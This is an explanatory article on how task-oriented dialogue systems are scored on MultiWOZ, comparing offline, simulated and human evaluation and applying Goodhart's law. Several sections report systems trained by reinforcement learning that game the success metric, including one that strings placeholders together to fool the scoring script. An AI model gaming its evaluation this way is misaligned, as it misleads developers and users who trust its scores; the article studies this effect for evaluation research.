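# Optimising dialogue systems against a metric, and why rankings change between offline and interactive evaluation

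## How dialogue systems are scored with and without a live user

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person in writing or speech. Some are open-domain chatbots, which talk about whatever the user brings up. Others are task-oriented and help a user reach a concrete goal, such as booking a hotel or finding a train. This difference affects evaluation because anyone who knows what the user wanted can check a hotel booking, but a chat about films has no clear point at which it has succeeded.

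Researchers rank task-oriented dialogue systems either by running them over stored conversations and computing a score, which is repeatable and takes few resources, or by having somebody talk to them. The two rankings do not always agree, and they can differ greatly when developers have trained a system to maximise its score on stored conversations.

*Structured Fusion Networks for Dialog* (Mehri, Srinivasan and Eskenazi, 2019) describes the traditional design of a task-oriented system as a chain of components. The first turns the user's sentence into a structured record of what the user wants ("hotel, centre, four stars"). This record is called the dialogue state, and the system updates it as the conversation goes on. A dialogue manager then combines the state with the results of a database search and chooses an action, such as offering a hotel or asking about price. The rule it uses to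 choose is called the policy. The last component puts the chosen action into words. In many newer systems, called end-to-end, one neural network learns the whole path from conversation to reply. Most of these still predict a dialogue state, because the database search requires it.

The standard test dataset is *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), which contains 10,438 written conversations between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre. They cover hotels, restaurants, trains and four other domains, and were collected from 1,249 crowd workers, who played both roles. The worker playing the tourist received a goal, such as finding a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi and booking it for three people and five nights. The worker playing the clerk typed the tourist's wishes into a form that searched a database. A goal contains constraints, which narrow the search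 (area, price range), and requests, which are details the tourist wants to learn about the place (phone number, postcode). Budzianowski and colleagues set aside about 1,000 conversations for testing.

### Scores from stored conversations

In offline, or corpus-based, evaluation, the system generates the clerk's replies in a recorded dialogue, while the tourist's lines stay unchanged. Many developers use no other evaluation. In *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) examined 13 systems built for MultiWOZ. Seven had reported only the three standard corpus scores, and two had included human evaluation of full dialogues.

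An invented conversation shows how the scores work. A tourist wants a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, along with its phone number and postcode. In the stored version, the tourist states the three constraints, and the clerk answers, "Alder House has all of that. Shall I book it?" The tourist writes, "Yes, book that one. What's the phone number?" The clerk makes the booking and gives the number. The tourist then asks for the postcode and gets it.

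Now a system replaces the clerk. It answers the opening line with "There are two such hotels. What price range would you like?" Its second reply is "Alder House is booked. The phone number is 01223 555010." Its third gives the postcode.

Before scoring, replies must be in delexicalised form, with placeholders instead of names and numbers, as in "[name] is booked. The phone number is [phone]." Most systems write the placeholders directly. This format keeps an error in a hotel's name from affecting the score. However, Nekvinda and Dušek note that nobody can converse with such a system until another program fills in the placeholders.

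The scoring script then reads the replies in order. Whenever a reply contains a name placeholder, the script searches the database with the current dialogue state and records the result as the system's offer. The first reply in the example has no name placeholder, so the script records nothing. The second has one, and the search for a central four-star hotel with wifi returns Alder House. The Inform rate, which some papers call the match rate, is the share of dialogues in which the last recorded offer fits the goal's constraints in every domain the goal covers. The corpus success rate, usually just called Success, is the share of dialogues that pass Inform and whose replies also mention every detail the goal requests, so it can never exceed the Inform rate. The example passes both, since its replies include [phone] and [postcode] placeholders.

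Papers do not always use metric names consistently. *DyBBT* (2025), a paper on dialogue policies, uses "Inform" for the share of requested details that the system supplies, which is closer to the second half of the MultiWOZ Success test than to MultiWOZ Inform.

Inform and Success do not fall when a system gives information the user did not request. Reciting the phone number, postcode, address and star rating of every hotel therefore carries no penalty, and it may answer a request that the system would otherwise have missed. For this reason, *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (2019) uses F1, which balances recall (how much of the requested information the system gave) against precision (how much of the information it gave had been requested). A policy that lists every attribute gains recall but loses precision.

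The third score, BLEU, comes from machine translation and compares the wording of a reply with the clerk's. It is the geometric mean of the shares of the reply's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the human reference, multiplied by a penalty if the text is shorter than the reference. Scores range from 0 to 100. In the example, the system's third reply might match the clerk's word for word and score 100. Its first reply, which asks about price, shares only punctuation with the clerk's "Alder House has all of that. Shall I book it?" and scores zero, although a clerk could sensibly ask about price. MultiWOZ has only one reference per turn, while a conversation usually allows many good replies. In *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022) found that a system called MTTOD averaged a BLEU of 19.47 even though 4,686 of its 7,372 replies, almost two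 thirds, scored below 1.

Developers often fold the three numbers into a combined score:

Combined = (Inform + Success) / 2 + BLEU

Mehri and colleagues used this score both to choose the best version of a model during development and to report results. Its maximum is 200, so it is not a percentage. One system listed in *Improving Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogue System with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has an Inform rate of 88.0, a Success rate of 80.4 and a BLEU of 17.4, which gives 84.2 + 17.4 = 101.6. In practice the total depends mostly on the task scores. Across the 13 systems that Nekvinda and Dušek rescored, the average of Inform and Success ranged over about 42 points and BLEU over about 10. Gaining ten points of Success while losing four points of BLEU raises the total by one point. The human clerks' own replies scored 93.7 on Inform and 90.9 on Success under the same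 scripts (other scripts give different numbers), so a system that beats those figures is not necessarily a better clerk than the people were.

The weakness of this method is that the tourist's turns are already written, so the tourist cannot object to a bad reply. In the example, the system asks about price and the tourist answers, "Yes, book that one", although the system has not offered anything. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022) calls the result a pseudo-dialogue, a sequence made by placing a system's replies between stored user turns that were never answers to them. It calls the incoherence context mismatch. *LAVA* (2020), which trains a system on the corpus success rate, describes the next user turn as "not altered and simply retrieved from the corpus". If the system had opened with "We have no hotels", the tourist would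 still have written "Yes, book that one", and Inform and Success would have been the same, because the script records nothing from a reply without placeholders.

Nekvinda and Dušek give a real example in which a user wants a cheap Chinese restaurant. The human clerk had offered one, but UBAR, the system under test, asks which area the user prefers. The stored user reply is "Yes, go ahead and book it", and UBAR announces a booking. In the next turn, the user says there is no need to book. The dialogue still passes both Inform and Success. The dialogue state also contains an area, the centre, which neither the user nor UBAR had mentioned. It came from the human clerk's reply, because in this set-up the system reads the true stored history before each turn and the script assembles the pseudo-dialogue only for scoring.

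Context mismatch can also lower a good system's score. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user is looking for Indian food, the original clerk asks about price, and the user answers, "Expensive would be great." A system that reasonably asks about area instead still receives the answer about price. If its later replies are based on that mismatched history, they may get worse even though the policy is not at fault.

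Offline tests give a further advantage to systems that researchers compare on policy alone. These systems receive the correct dialogue state from the dataset's annotations, so the database search uses the right constraints whether or not the system understood the user. For these systems, Inform measures little more than whether the system writes a name placeholder at a suitable moment.

### Simulated and paid users

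Interactive evaluation scores whole conversations in which a person or a user simulator, a program that plays the user, responds to the system. The classic simulator design is the agenda-based one that Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues described in 2007 in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. It represents the user by a goal, which consists of constraints and requests much as in MultiWOZ, and an agenda, which is a stack of things the user still has to say. At the start, the simulator converts every constraint into a statement and every request into a question, and puts "goodbye" at the bottom of the stack. On each turn, it takes a small number of items off the top and outputs them as the user's turn. For each item in the system's answer, it then pushes something new onto the stack, with probabilities that depend on the goal, and it removes anything that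 has become unnecessary.

In the paper's example, the simulated user wants a central bar that serves beer. The system answers, "Ok, a wine bar. What pricerange?" The simulated user puts a correction on the stack above an answer about price, so it says "No, beer please!" and gives the price only after the misunderstanding is resolved. A tourist in a stored dialogue cannot make such a correction. In the hotel example, a simulated tourist would have answered the question about price and turned down a three-star hotel.

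*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) points out that this kind of simulator, often called rule-based, is a probabilistic framework whose probabilities a developer can set by hand or learn from data. Setting them by hand is laborious. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) reports that even a simple restaurant search has many corner cases, and that writing the rules takes expertise and is error-prone.

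Schatzmann and colleagues set their simulator's parameters by hand, trained a policy on simulated conversations, and then had 40 people hold 160 conversations with the system. It recommended a correct venue in 145 of them (90.6%), with a speech recogniser whose word error rate was about 30%. A policy learned from a simulated user can therefore work for real ones. However, the test involved only one policy, so it does not show whether the simulator would rank several systems in the same order as people would.

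Language models can now simulate users with far less manual work, but they introduce faults of their own. In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list common ones, including dropping part of the user's goal and revealing information that the system should have had to ask for. To address these faults, they bring back the agenda as an explicit stack, which a language model updates using a few permitted operations before it writes the user's line. They also rebuilt MultiWOZ as an interactive test in which the system can change the database and is checked on the database's final state.

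Zheng and colleagues' results show how much a system's success rate depends on the user simulator. They tested the same system with two simulators that used the same large language model and differed only in method. On retail tasks, the system succeeded 50.4% of the time with a plainly prompted simulator and 64.4% with the agenda-based one. On airline tasks, success fell from 47.2% to 42.4% with the agenda-based simulator, although it scored higher for faithful behaviour in both domains. Zheng and colleagues treat the success rate as only a secondary sign of a simulator's quality because a simulator that leaks information can inflate it.

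The remaining option is to pay people to talk to the system. Lubis and colleagues gave crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a randomly generated goal, had them talk to a system, and asked whether they had reached the goal and how they would rate the system from 1 to 5. Such trials take time and money, so developers usually run them once, at the end. The results are also noisier than they look. With 400 conversations per system, a success rate of 63% has a 95% margin of error of nearly five percentage points either way. Paid workers with assigned goals also only approximate real customers, because they don't need the trip they are booking.

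| Method | What it holds fixed | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations | The goal and every line the user says | Very low once the dataset exists | Any reaction to the system's replies |
| User simulator | The goal and the program that plays the user | Low per conversation; high to build well | Behaviour the simulator lacks; its errors enter the score |
| Paid users | The goal and the instructions | High for every system tested | Real needs and real stakes |

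### Goodhart's law

A score can become less reliable once developers train a system on it, an effect usually called Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart argued in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. The better-known wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

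In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways that optimising a measure can fail to achieve what one wants. They call the measure the "proxy" and what one wants the "goal".

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus random error, so the system that scores highest probably has a lucky error as well as real merit. A team that trains fifty versions of a system and publishes the one with the best Success rate should expect it to do a little worse on fresh dialogues. In the simplest case, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of a lead that is real equals, on average, the variance of quality divided by the total variance, which is half if quality and error have equal variance.

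Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a range where the proxy no longer relates to the goal as it did before. Among ordinary systems, those that mention more of the requested details may well serve users better, but a system that packs every detail into every reply is outside the range where this was observed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate.

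In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are both long and good, but training a system to write longer answers does not make it more informative.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. For example, a developer who needs a record score for a publication could choose whichever of several scoring scripts gives the system the highest score.

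Manheim and Garrabrant add that the forms often occur together, and a system trained on corpus success could show several at once. The forms affect rankings differently. With normally distributed error, regressional Goodhart makes the leading system's expected advantage smaller than its score suggests, but that system is still the better bet. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers the case where the gap between proxy and goal follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal itself, so that enormous gaps are rare but not negligible. Among the very top scorers, a higher score then goes with a lower value of the goal, which makes the leader a worse choice than a runner-up.

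### Comparing two rankings

A rank reversal occurs when system A beats system B on one measure and B beats A on another. Rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems.

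Suppose that four invented systems have the following success rates.

| System | Stored conversations | Live users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% (1st) | 60% (4th) |
| B | 80% (2nd) | 85% (1st) |
| C | 75% (3rd) | 70% (2nd) |
| D | 70% (4th) | 65% (3rd) |

The squared differences are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the correlation is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. Without A, the correlation is exactly 1, because the other three systems are in the same order on both measures. The corpus score therefore looks useless only when A is included. Correlations across so few systems are unreliable in any case, since two unrelated rankings of four would agree perfectly one time in 24.

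If A is the only system trained on the corpus score, the table supports only the narrow claim that the metric became poor for A. The metric ordered B, C and D correctly, so the table doesn't support the claim that it is poor for every system. To show that a metric is poor in general, an evaluator has to find that it also misorders systems that nobody trained on it. BLEU may be such a metric, since Nekvinda and Dušek cite earlier work in which translation metrics correlated very weakly with human judgements of dialogue replies. The best evidence that training spoiled a metric comes from testing one system offline and with live users, both before and after the training, and finding that the corpus score rises while the live result stays flat or drops. Test conditions also have to match, because a system that is given the correct dialogue state offline but must work it out for itself with live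 users can fall in the live ranking even if the metric is sound and nobody trained on it.

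## Training a system on the MultiWOZ success rate

The first end-to-end systems for MultiWOZ learned by imitation. Training adjusted the network to make the human clerk's reply more probable, given the conversation so far. These systems met the Success criterion in only about 60% of test dialogues. A likely reason is that imitation gives every word of a reply the same weight, whether it is part of a pleasantry or the phone number the tourist asked for.

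Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, trained a system on Success directly. They used reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a system so that it earns more of a numerical reward. RL normally needs something to interact with, and MultiWOZ had no user simulator at the time, so they made do with the stored dialogues. After a round of imitation, training repeated four steps:

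1. Pick a random dialogue from the training set.
2. Have the system write a reply at every clerk turn, each time reading the original conversation up to that point. Its own earlier replies never enter this history.
3. Compute Success on the replies.
4. Change the system's parameters by policy gradient, which makes the choices behind a good result more probable and those behind a bad result less probable.

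The fourth step follows this formula:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log p(zₜ | cₜ) ]

Here θ is the system's parameters and J(θ) is its expected reward, so ∇J(θ) is the direction of change in θ that raises the expected reward fastest. E is an average over dialogues and the system's random choices, and the sum runs over the clerk's turns t. The context cₜ is the stored conversation up to turn t, together with the correct dialogue state from the annotations. The action zₜ is what the system chose to do at that turn, and p(zₜ | cₜ) is the probability it gave that action. A step along ∇ log p makes the action more probable, and Rₜ sets the size and sign of the step. Rₜ adds up the rewards from turn t to the end, shrinking each one slightly for every turn of delay, and subtracts a baseline, typically an average reward, to reduce noise.

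On MultiWOZ, a reply's position in the dialogue hardly affects how much credit it receives. The success reward arrives once, at the end, and Zhao and colleagues discounted it by 1% per turn. In a dialogue with seven clerk turns, the first reply therefore receives 94% of the credit that the last one does. If the dialogue succeeds, training makes useless replies more probable along with useful ones, and only averaging over many dialogues can separate them.

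Zhao and colleagues compare the set-up to a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which a program sees a situation, picks an action, collects a reward and then gets a new situation that its action did not influence. A news site picking a headline for each visitor is one example. The comparison is loose, because one reward covers all the replies in a dialogue, but it captures the main difference from a conversation. The tourist's next message is always the one typed in 2018, whatever the system writes. In a real conversation, a system can learn that asking about price early saves time later. In this set-up, a question brings in no information and a confusing reply does no harm. The reward depends only on whether the right placeholders appear somewhere in the replies. Dušek (2025) calls the method "fake RL" in the lecture slides *End-to-end Task-Oriented Systems*.

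### Choosing words or choosing latent actions

The formula does not specify what counts as an action. The simplest option is to treat each word as an action, so the system chooses from its whole vocabulary at each step and zₜ becomes a long series of choices. Zhao and colleagues list two problems with this. A dialogue can contain hundreds of words, so it is hard to tell which ones led to the reward. The updates also change the part of the network that forms sentences, and because Success does not depend on grammar, they can make the sentences less grammatical.

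Their alternative, latent action reinforcement learning (LaRL), splits the network in two. An encoder reads the context and picks a code, and a decoder turns the code into words. The codes are the system's actions, and they are called "latent" because the network learns them during imitation, without labels. In the version that did best on MultiWOZ, a code has ten variables with twenty possible values each, giving about ten trillion combinations. RL then updates only the encoder, so the reward can change which code the system picks, but the decoder still writes sentences the way it learned to from human clerks.

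| System | Perplexity | BLEU | Inform | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, imitation only | 3.98 | 18.9 | 71.33% | 60.96% |
| Word-level, after RL | 17.11 | 1.4 | 80.5% | 79.07% |
| Latent-action, imitation only | 4.05 | 19.1 | 67.98% | 57.36% |
| Latent-action, after RL | 5.22 | 12.8 | 82.78% | 79.2% |
| Human clerks | – | – | 90% | 82.3% |

The two methods tie on Success, since the 0.13-point difference is about one dialogue in the test set of 1,000, but their language is very different. Perplexity is roughly the average number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the human clerk's next word, so lower is better. It rose from 4 to 17 for the word-level system, and BLEU fell almost to zero. When a tourist gave a travel day and an arrival time, the reply stated the day twice and trailed off with "[train_id] [train_id] [value_count] [train_id] leaving". Zhao and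 colleagues concluded that the system had learned to output entities continuously to "fool the evaluation script".

The scoring rules of the time help explain the choice of placeholder. According to *LAVA*, the original MultiWOZ script checked for a train ID even in dialogues where the tourist had not requested one, so scattering [train_id] through the replies was an easy way to avoid failing. Consistent with this, the share of dialogues passing Inform that also passed Success rose from 85% before RL to 98% afterwards. This looks like extremal Goodhart, since training pushed the system far outside the range of ordinary replies.

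The word-level system's combined score falls only slightly, from 85.0 to 81.2, because the gain on the task scores makes up for most of the lost BLEU. The latent-action system before RL, which wrote normal English, scores 81.8. A developer who looked only at the combined score would think the two systems about equally good.

Zhao and colleagues also tried mixing one imitation update into every hundred RL updates. The word-level system then wrote a normal sentence about the train and offered to book a ticket, but its final reward was lower.

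Word-level RL does not always cause this collapse. *Modelling Hierarchical Structure between Dialogue Policy and Natural Language Generator* (2020), which introduced the HDNO system, reports a new run of word-level RL on MultiWOZ that reached 86.59% Success, under a revised script, with a BLEU of 14.08. The paper doesn't explain why this run avoided the collapse seen in the 2019 run. Dušek advises avoiding word-level RL, adding a reward for fluency or mixing in imitation, although the problem is smaller for systems that start from a pretrained language model.

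The latent-action system, LaRL, also lost a third of its BLEU. Its sample reply gives the train's departure and arrival times and places and offers to book. This is a sensible reply, only longer than what a clerk might have written, so some of the loss may be harmless, though BLEU can't be used to confirm that. With live users, LaRL did far worse than its corpus score suggests.

### A curve to catch degenerate language

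Zhao and colleagues proposed a check for this kind of failure, the language-constrained reward curve. During RL, the developer saves the system at regular intervals and records two numbers for each saved version i: its perplexity pᵢ on human test dialogues and its average reward Rᵢ. The curve then shows, for any perplexity limit x, the best reward that any version achieved while staying under the limit:

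y(x) = max Rᵢ, over all versions i with pᵢ < x

A good system's curve rises high near the left edge, where the limit is strict. With a limit of 6, the final latent-action system is within the limit, so its 79.2% counts. The final word-level system, at 17.11, exceeds the limit, so its curve at that point shows only an earlier version's result. On MultiWOZ, the word-level curves rose only as the limit loosened. Word-level RL had the same trade-off in the same paper's negotiation task against a simulated user.

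The curve is more informative than a single pair of scores because it shows how much language quality is lost for each gain in reward. But on MultiWOZ both axes are computed from stored dialogues, so a system could do well on both by answering every opening line with a well-formed sentence containing a hotel's name, phone number, postcode and address. The language check catches broken English, but not fluent replies that have nothing to do with what the user just said. Taking the maximum at each limit also selects the luckiest version, which slightly inflates every system's scores.

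### LAVA and the human clerks

LAVA, published in 2020, kept the four training steps but changed how the system learns its codes. In LaRL the encoder derives a code from the context alone, and LAVA's developers suspected that these codes described the situation more than the reply. They therefore began with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a clerk's reply into a code and reconstructs the reply from it. To make reconstruction possible, the code has to capture what the reply does, such as confirming a taxi. In the best-performing version, a new encoder then learned to pick codes from the context, with a penalty for straying from the code that the autoencoder assigned to the human reply. The last step was RL with Success as the only reward.

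Reinforcement learning raised Success from 57.96% to 83.38% and lowered BLEU from about 18 to 12. The system was small, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and took one to three hours to train on a single graphics card. It used only the last two turns of dialogue, along with the annotated state and database result.

The paper's headline figure is higher, at 94.8%, because it uses a revised scoring script that dropped the unrequested train ID. When LAVA's developers re-scored the same system with the revised script, Inform rose from 85.59% to 97.5%. So of the 37 points between LAVA after imitation and the published result, RL accounts for 25 and the change of script for 11.

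*LAVA* compares the 94.8% with 82.28% for human clerks and describes the system as surpassing human performance. The human figure matches the one Zhao and colleagues published a year earlier, before the rule changed. On the original script, LAVA's lead over the clerks is 1.1 points rather than 12.5. The paper names the fixed user turns as a limitation and says that testing with people had yet to be done. In later tests with people, LAVA did worse than systems with lower corpus scores.

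Another result in the paper shows that a system can get high task scores with little information. LAVA's developers trained a version that received only the last four turns of conversation, with no dialogue state and no database result. It scored 91.8% on Inform and 81.8% on Success under the revised script, ahead of the larger systems in the comparison. This version could not check which hotels existed, and since it predicted no dialogue state, the script must have searched the database using the annotated state.

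### Thirteen systems under one script

By 2021, published MultiWOZ scores had been computed with several scripts and several ways of preparing the text. Nekvinda and Dušek removed these differences by scoring 13 systems, seven end-to-end and six that optimise only the policy, with a single script. LAVA, which was trained on the Success metric, still beat the human clerks whose conversations defined that metric, by 93.5% to 90.9%, but the lead had shrunk to 2.6 points.

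Across the test set, the human replies contained 25,212 different three-word sequences, while LAVA's contained 708 and HDNO's 315. The systems trained with RL were the least varied. Going by the formula, this is probably because once a few replies reliably earn the reward, each update makes them more probable at the expense of all others, and Success does not reward variety.

HDNO is the more worrying of the two because its other scores gave no hint of this. Its BLEU in the original paper was 18.85, close to that of systems trained by imitation. Its training also included a reward for fluency, based on how probable a language model found each word after the one before. That reward made little difference (with Success alone, BLEU was 18.51), and such a model favours common phrases anyway. A small stock of phrases is not a failure in itself, since a routine job such as selling tickets needs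 very few. But it does suggest that the system gives much the same reply in situations that call for different ones. Stored user turns can't expose this problem because they stay the same whatever the system says.

Nekvinda and Dušek concluded that nobody could directly compare the scores that developers had reported. Several choices cause the differences:

- **Which details count.** The train-ID rule alone moved LAVA by 11 points.
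- **Which dialogue state the script searches with.** The annotated state hides a system's misunderstandings, while the system's own predicted state exposes them. *ESAinsTOD* (2026), for example, specifies that its evaluation uses the predicted state.
- **Which version of the dataset supplies the goals and annotations.** The HDNO paper gives human clerks 82.7% on MultiWOZ 2.0 and 79.1% on version 2.1, although the newer version mainly corrects annotations and changes only 146 utterances.
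- **How the text is prepared for BLEU.** Developers replace names with different placeholders and split sentences into words differently, which changes how many sequences match.

These choices can change the ranking because they don't affect every system's score equally. In the HDNO paper, word-level RL beats LaRL on the combined score by 102.5 to 101.3 on MultiWOZ 2.0, but LaRL beats word-level RL by 102.6 to 101.8 on version 2.1. The reversal is larger for MinTL and SOLOIST, two systems trained without RL. Their developers reported combined scores on version 2.0 of 97.8 for MinTL and 95.7 for SOLOIST. Under the shared script, which uses the annotations of version 2.2, SOLOIST scores 90.9 and MinTL 89.0. A gap of a few points between systems from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better, even if the metric measures the right thing.

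### MultiWOZ scores in 2025 and 2026

New papers still rank systems this way. *Spec-TOD* (2025) fine-tunes an eight-billion-parameter language model and reports Inform, Success, BLEU and the combined score on three versions of MultiWOZ. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) uses the same four metrics to compare language models that work from prompts alone. *ESAinsTOD* (March 2026) calls the combined score a common overall metric for end-to-end systems.

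*DarwinTOD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the highest score among these papers. Its system, running on GPT-5.1, reached 99.1% Inform, 96.2% Success and a BLEU of 22.94 on MultiWOZ 2.0, for a combined score of 120.59. The best earlier system in the paper's table scored 113.88, and the oldest entries, from 2020, scored in the nineties.

DarwinTOD uses a different method from LaRL but, in its main experiments, also improves its success on conversations in which the user cannot react. It leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and keeps a bank of written strategies, such as advice on how to handle a hotel request. Each strategy has a fitness score that rises when dialogues succeed and falls when they fail or when other components criticise the result. Fitter strategies are selected more often, and a language model rewrites those involved in failures. The framework includes a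 user simulator, but the main experiments take the next user turn from the dataset. In a version with a smaller model, Success was 70.96% with fixed, hand-written strategies and 92.86% with evolved ones, a gain of about 22 points that happens to match LaRL's.

There is no sign in the published numbers of a collapse like the one in 2019. BLEU rose from 19.17 to 21.74 during the process. In Zhang and colleagues' study with real users, the success rate was 3.5 points higher in the second half of the dialogues than in the first, and conversations were 2.4 turns shorter. This is good evidence that the system improves with use. But the study compares DarwinTOD with itself at an earlier stage, so it can't confirm that DarwinTOD would beat the other systems in the table.

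*Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (Saedi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% on both Inform and Success for the MultiWOZ 2.2 test dialogues that cover a single domain. On the same dialogues, LAVA scores 94.5% and 93.4% with Nekvinda and Dušek's script. The new system suits the metric very well because it collects the user's constraints and then prints a table of every matching place with all its details. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a restaurant's postcode and address, and the system responds by asking whether there are any other constraints. A live user would have had to ask again, but the recorded user says that will be all, and the system then prints the table.

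The systems were not tested under equal conditions either. Saedi and colleagues found a dialogue in which the user reverses the direction of a train journey but the labelled goal keeps the old one, and they argue that the system should follow the corrected goal. They also told their system to ignore the distinction between hotels and guesthouses because it caused problems in the test data. Both are reasonable responses to faulty labels, but the rival systems had no such help. Because of these labels, even a system that always did what the user wanted would score below 100% on the unmodified test.

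For prompted language models, BLEU has become the more awkward part of the combined score. Zhang and colleagues' table lists combined scores of 105.05 for UBAR, a 2021 system that learned the clerks' phrasing from the training data, and 98.50 for AutoTOD, a 2024 system without that training. The average of Inform and Success is 88.05 for both, so the whole gap comes from BLEU, which is lower for AutoTOD because it words its replies differently from the clerks.

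Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that BLEU is a poor measure of modern systems. They keep the combined score because nearly every comparable paper since 2020 has used it, and without it they could not compare their results with earlier work. Yet they copied the scores of all the earlier systems from the original papers, and Nekvinda and Dušek found that those scores were not directly comparable. Their table lists ProTOD, a 2025 system, at 83.3% Success on MultiWOZ 2.0. When Saedi and colleagues used the shared script to score ProTOD's output on single-domain dialogues, which should be easier, it got 56.9%.

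## Sixteen systems tested by component, by simulator and by people

Published MultiWOZ scores come from different scripts and test conditions, so comparing systems fairly requires running them in the same setup. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran 16 systems on ConvLab, an open-source platform for building and testing dialogue systems. They assembled the systems from up to four components: language understanding, a dialogue state tracker, a policy and a text generator. Four systems kept these components separate, ten merged some of them, and two were end-to-end.

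Each system talked to an agenda-based simulator about the same 1,000 user goals. A dialogue succeeded if, within 20 turns, the system offered places that met every constraint and gave every detail the user requested. The system and simulator exchanged ordinary sentences, so the system had to interpret what the user said and fill in real names and numbers. A system tested on policy alone doesn't have to do either when it is scored on a corpus. Takanobu and colleagues then had 100 crowd workers talk to each of five chosen systems and judge whether it had completed the task.

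### Component scores and whole systems

Developers usually test a new component on its own. Kim, Galley and colleagues (2019) warned in *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* that a better component does not necessarily make a better system, and some of the 16 systems are examples of this.

The most successful system in simulation completed 80.9% of its tasks. It used BERT, a pretrained language model, to understand the user, and hand-written rules for the tracker and the policy. Its generator picked a random human-written sentence from MultiWOZ that expressed the chosen action. When Takanobu and colleagues replaced this generator with SCLSTM, a neural network that writes new sentences, success dropped to 43.0%, even though SCLSTM had the better BLEU score (51.6 against 33.1). A random sentence with the right content rarely matches the wording of the reference, so it gets a low BLEU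 score despite telling the user what the system meant to say.

SCLSTM left out or wrongly added about 3% of the details it was supposed to express, and Takanobu and colleagues suggest that such errors matter more than BLEU. The simulator may also account for part of the drop. It measured success by what its own language-understanding component extracted from each reply, and this component was trained on MultiWOZ sentences like those the simpler generator reuses. People never tested the SCLSTM system, so the two explanations cannot be separated.

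The state trackers show a similar mismatch. Here each tracker worked with the same rule-based policy and the same sentence-picking generator.

| Tracker | Turns with a fully correct state | Task success in the full system |
|---|---|---|
| COMER | 48.79% | 17.3% |
| TRADE | 48.62% | 22.4% |
| SUMBT | 46.65% | 27.8% |
| MDBT | 15.57% | 18.8% |

TRADE, the most accurate tracker, produced the least successful system, although its 1.5-point deficit to MDBT could be noise. Its deficit to SUMBT is more reliable because it recurred with a different policy. With LaRL, the latent-action system that Zhao and colleagues trained on corpus success, SUMBT reached 40.4% success and TRADE 30.8%. Takanobu and colleagues suspect errors in the MultiWOZ annotations. A tracker that learns to reproduce those errors scores higher on accuracy without becoming more useful.

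All four trackers did far worse than BERT with a rule-based tracker, partly because of how the components fit together, which an accuracy score for the tracker alone would not show. These trackers record only the user's constraints, so if the user asks whether a restaurant booking is for 18:30, the rule-based policy receives a time but no sign that the user asked a question.

Other component scores predicted full-system rankings better. BERT beat MILU, the other language-understanding model, both when tested alone and in the full system. MDRG, HDSA and LaRL, three policies that write their own replies, had corpus success rates of 61.0%, 68.9% and 79.2%. In simulation, with all other components identical, their success rates were 19.2%, 34.3% and 47.7%. The order was the same, even though LaRL was the only one of the three trained on the corpus score.

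### Errors that accumulate over turns

The simulated success rates are much lower than the corpus ones partly because one mistake in a conversation can ruin the rest. A system that handles 95% of turns correctly but can never recover from an error would complete about 70% of seven-turn conversations and about 49% of fourteen-turn ones.

One of the simulated conversations shows how this happens. The system combined the SUMBT tracker with a rule-based policy. The simulated user wanted a moderately priced hotel with free parking, but the tracker recorded only the parking and missed the price. The system gave a booking reference number without offering a hotel. When the user asked for the postcode, the system thanked the user for using the service. The user asked twice more, and the system said goodbye each time.

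A corpus test that used the true dialogue state would not have revealed this failure, because the annotations would have supplied the missing price and the next turn would have started from the human clerk's conversation, without the stray reference number. *Robust Conversational AI with Grounded Text Generation* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes corpus evaluation as converting a conversation into a set of one-step tasks, which cannot test whether a system recovers from errors.

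Systems complete fewer tasks when the tasks span more domains. Takanobu and colleagues ran extra simulations with 100 goals each for one, two and three domains. The best system completed 87% of tasks with one domain, 78% with two and 69% with three. These rates are close to the 76% and 66% expected for two and three domains if each domain had an independent 87% chance of success. DAMD, an end-to-end system, went from 65% to 34% to 12%, whereas independent chances would give 42% and 27%. Its problems in one domain therefore seem to carry over to the next. The 20-turn limit probably contributed too, since DAMD's three-domain conversations averaged 18.6 turns.

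### LaRL and DAMD in three tests

LaRL and DAMD went through all three kinds of test. In the live tests shown here, LaRL worked with BERT and a rule-based tracker.

| System | Corpus success | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRL | 79.2% | 47.7% | 23% |
| DAMD | 60.4% | 48.5% | 23% |

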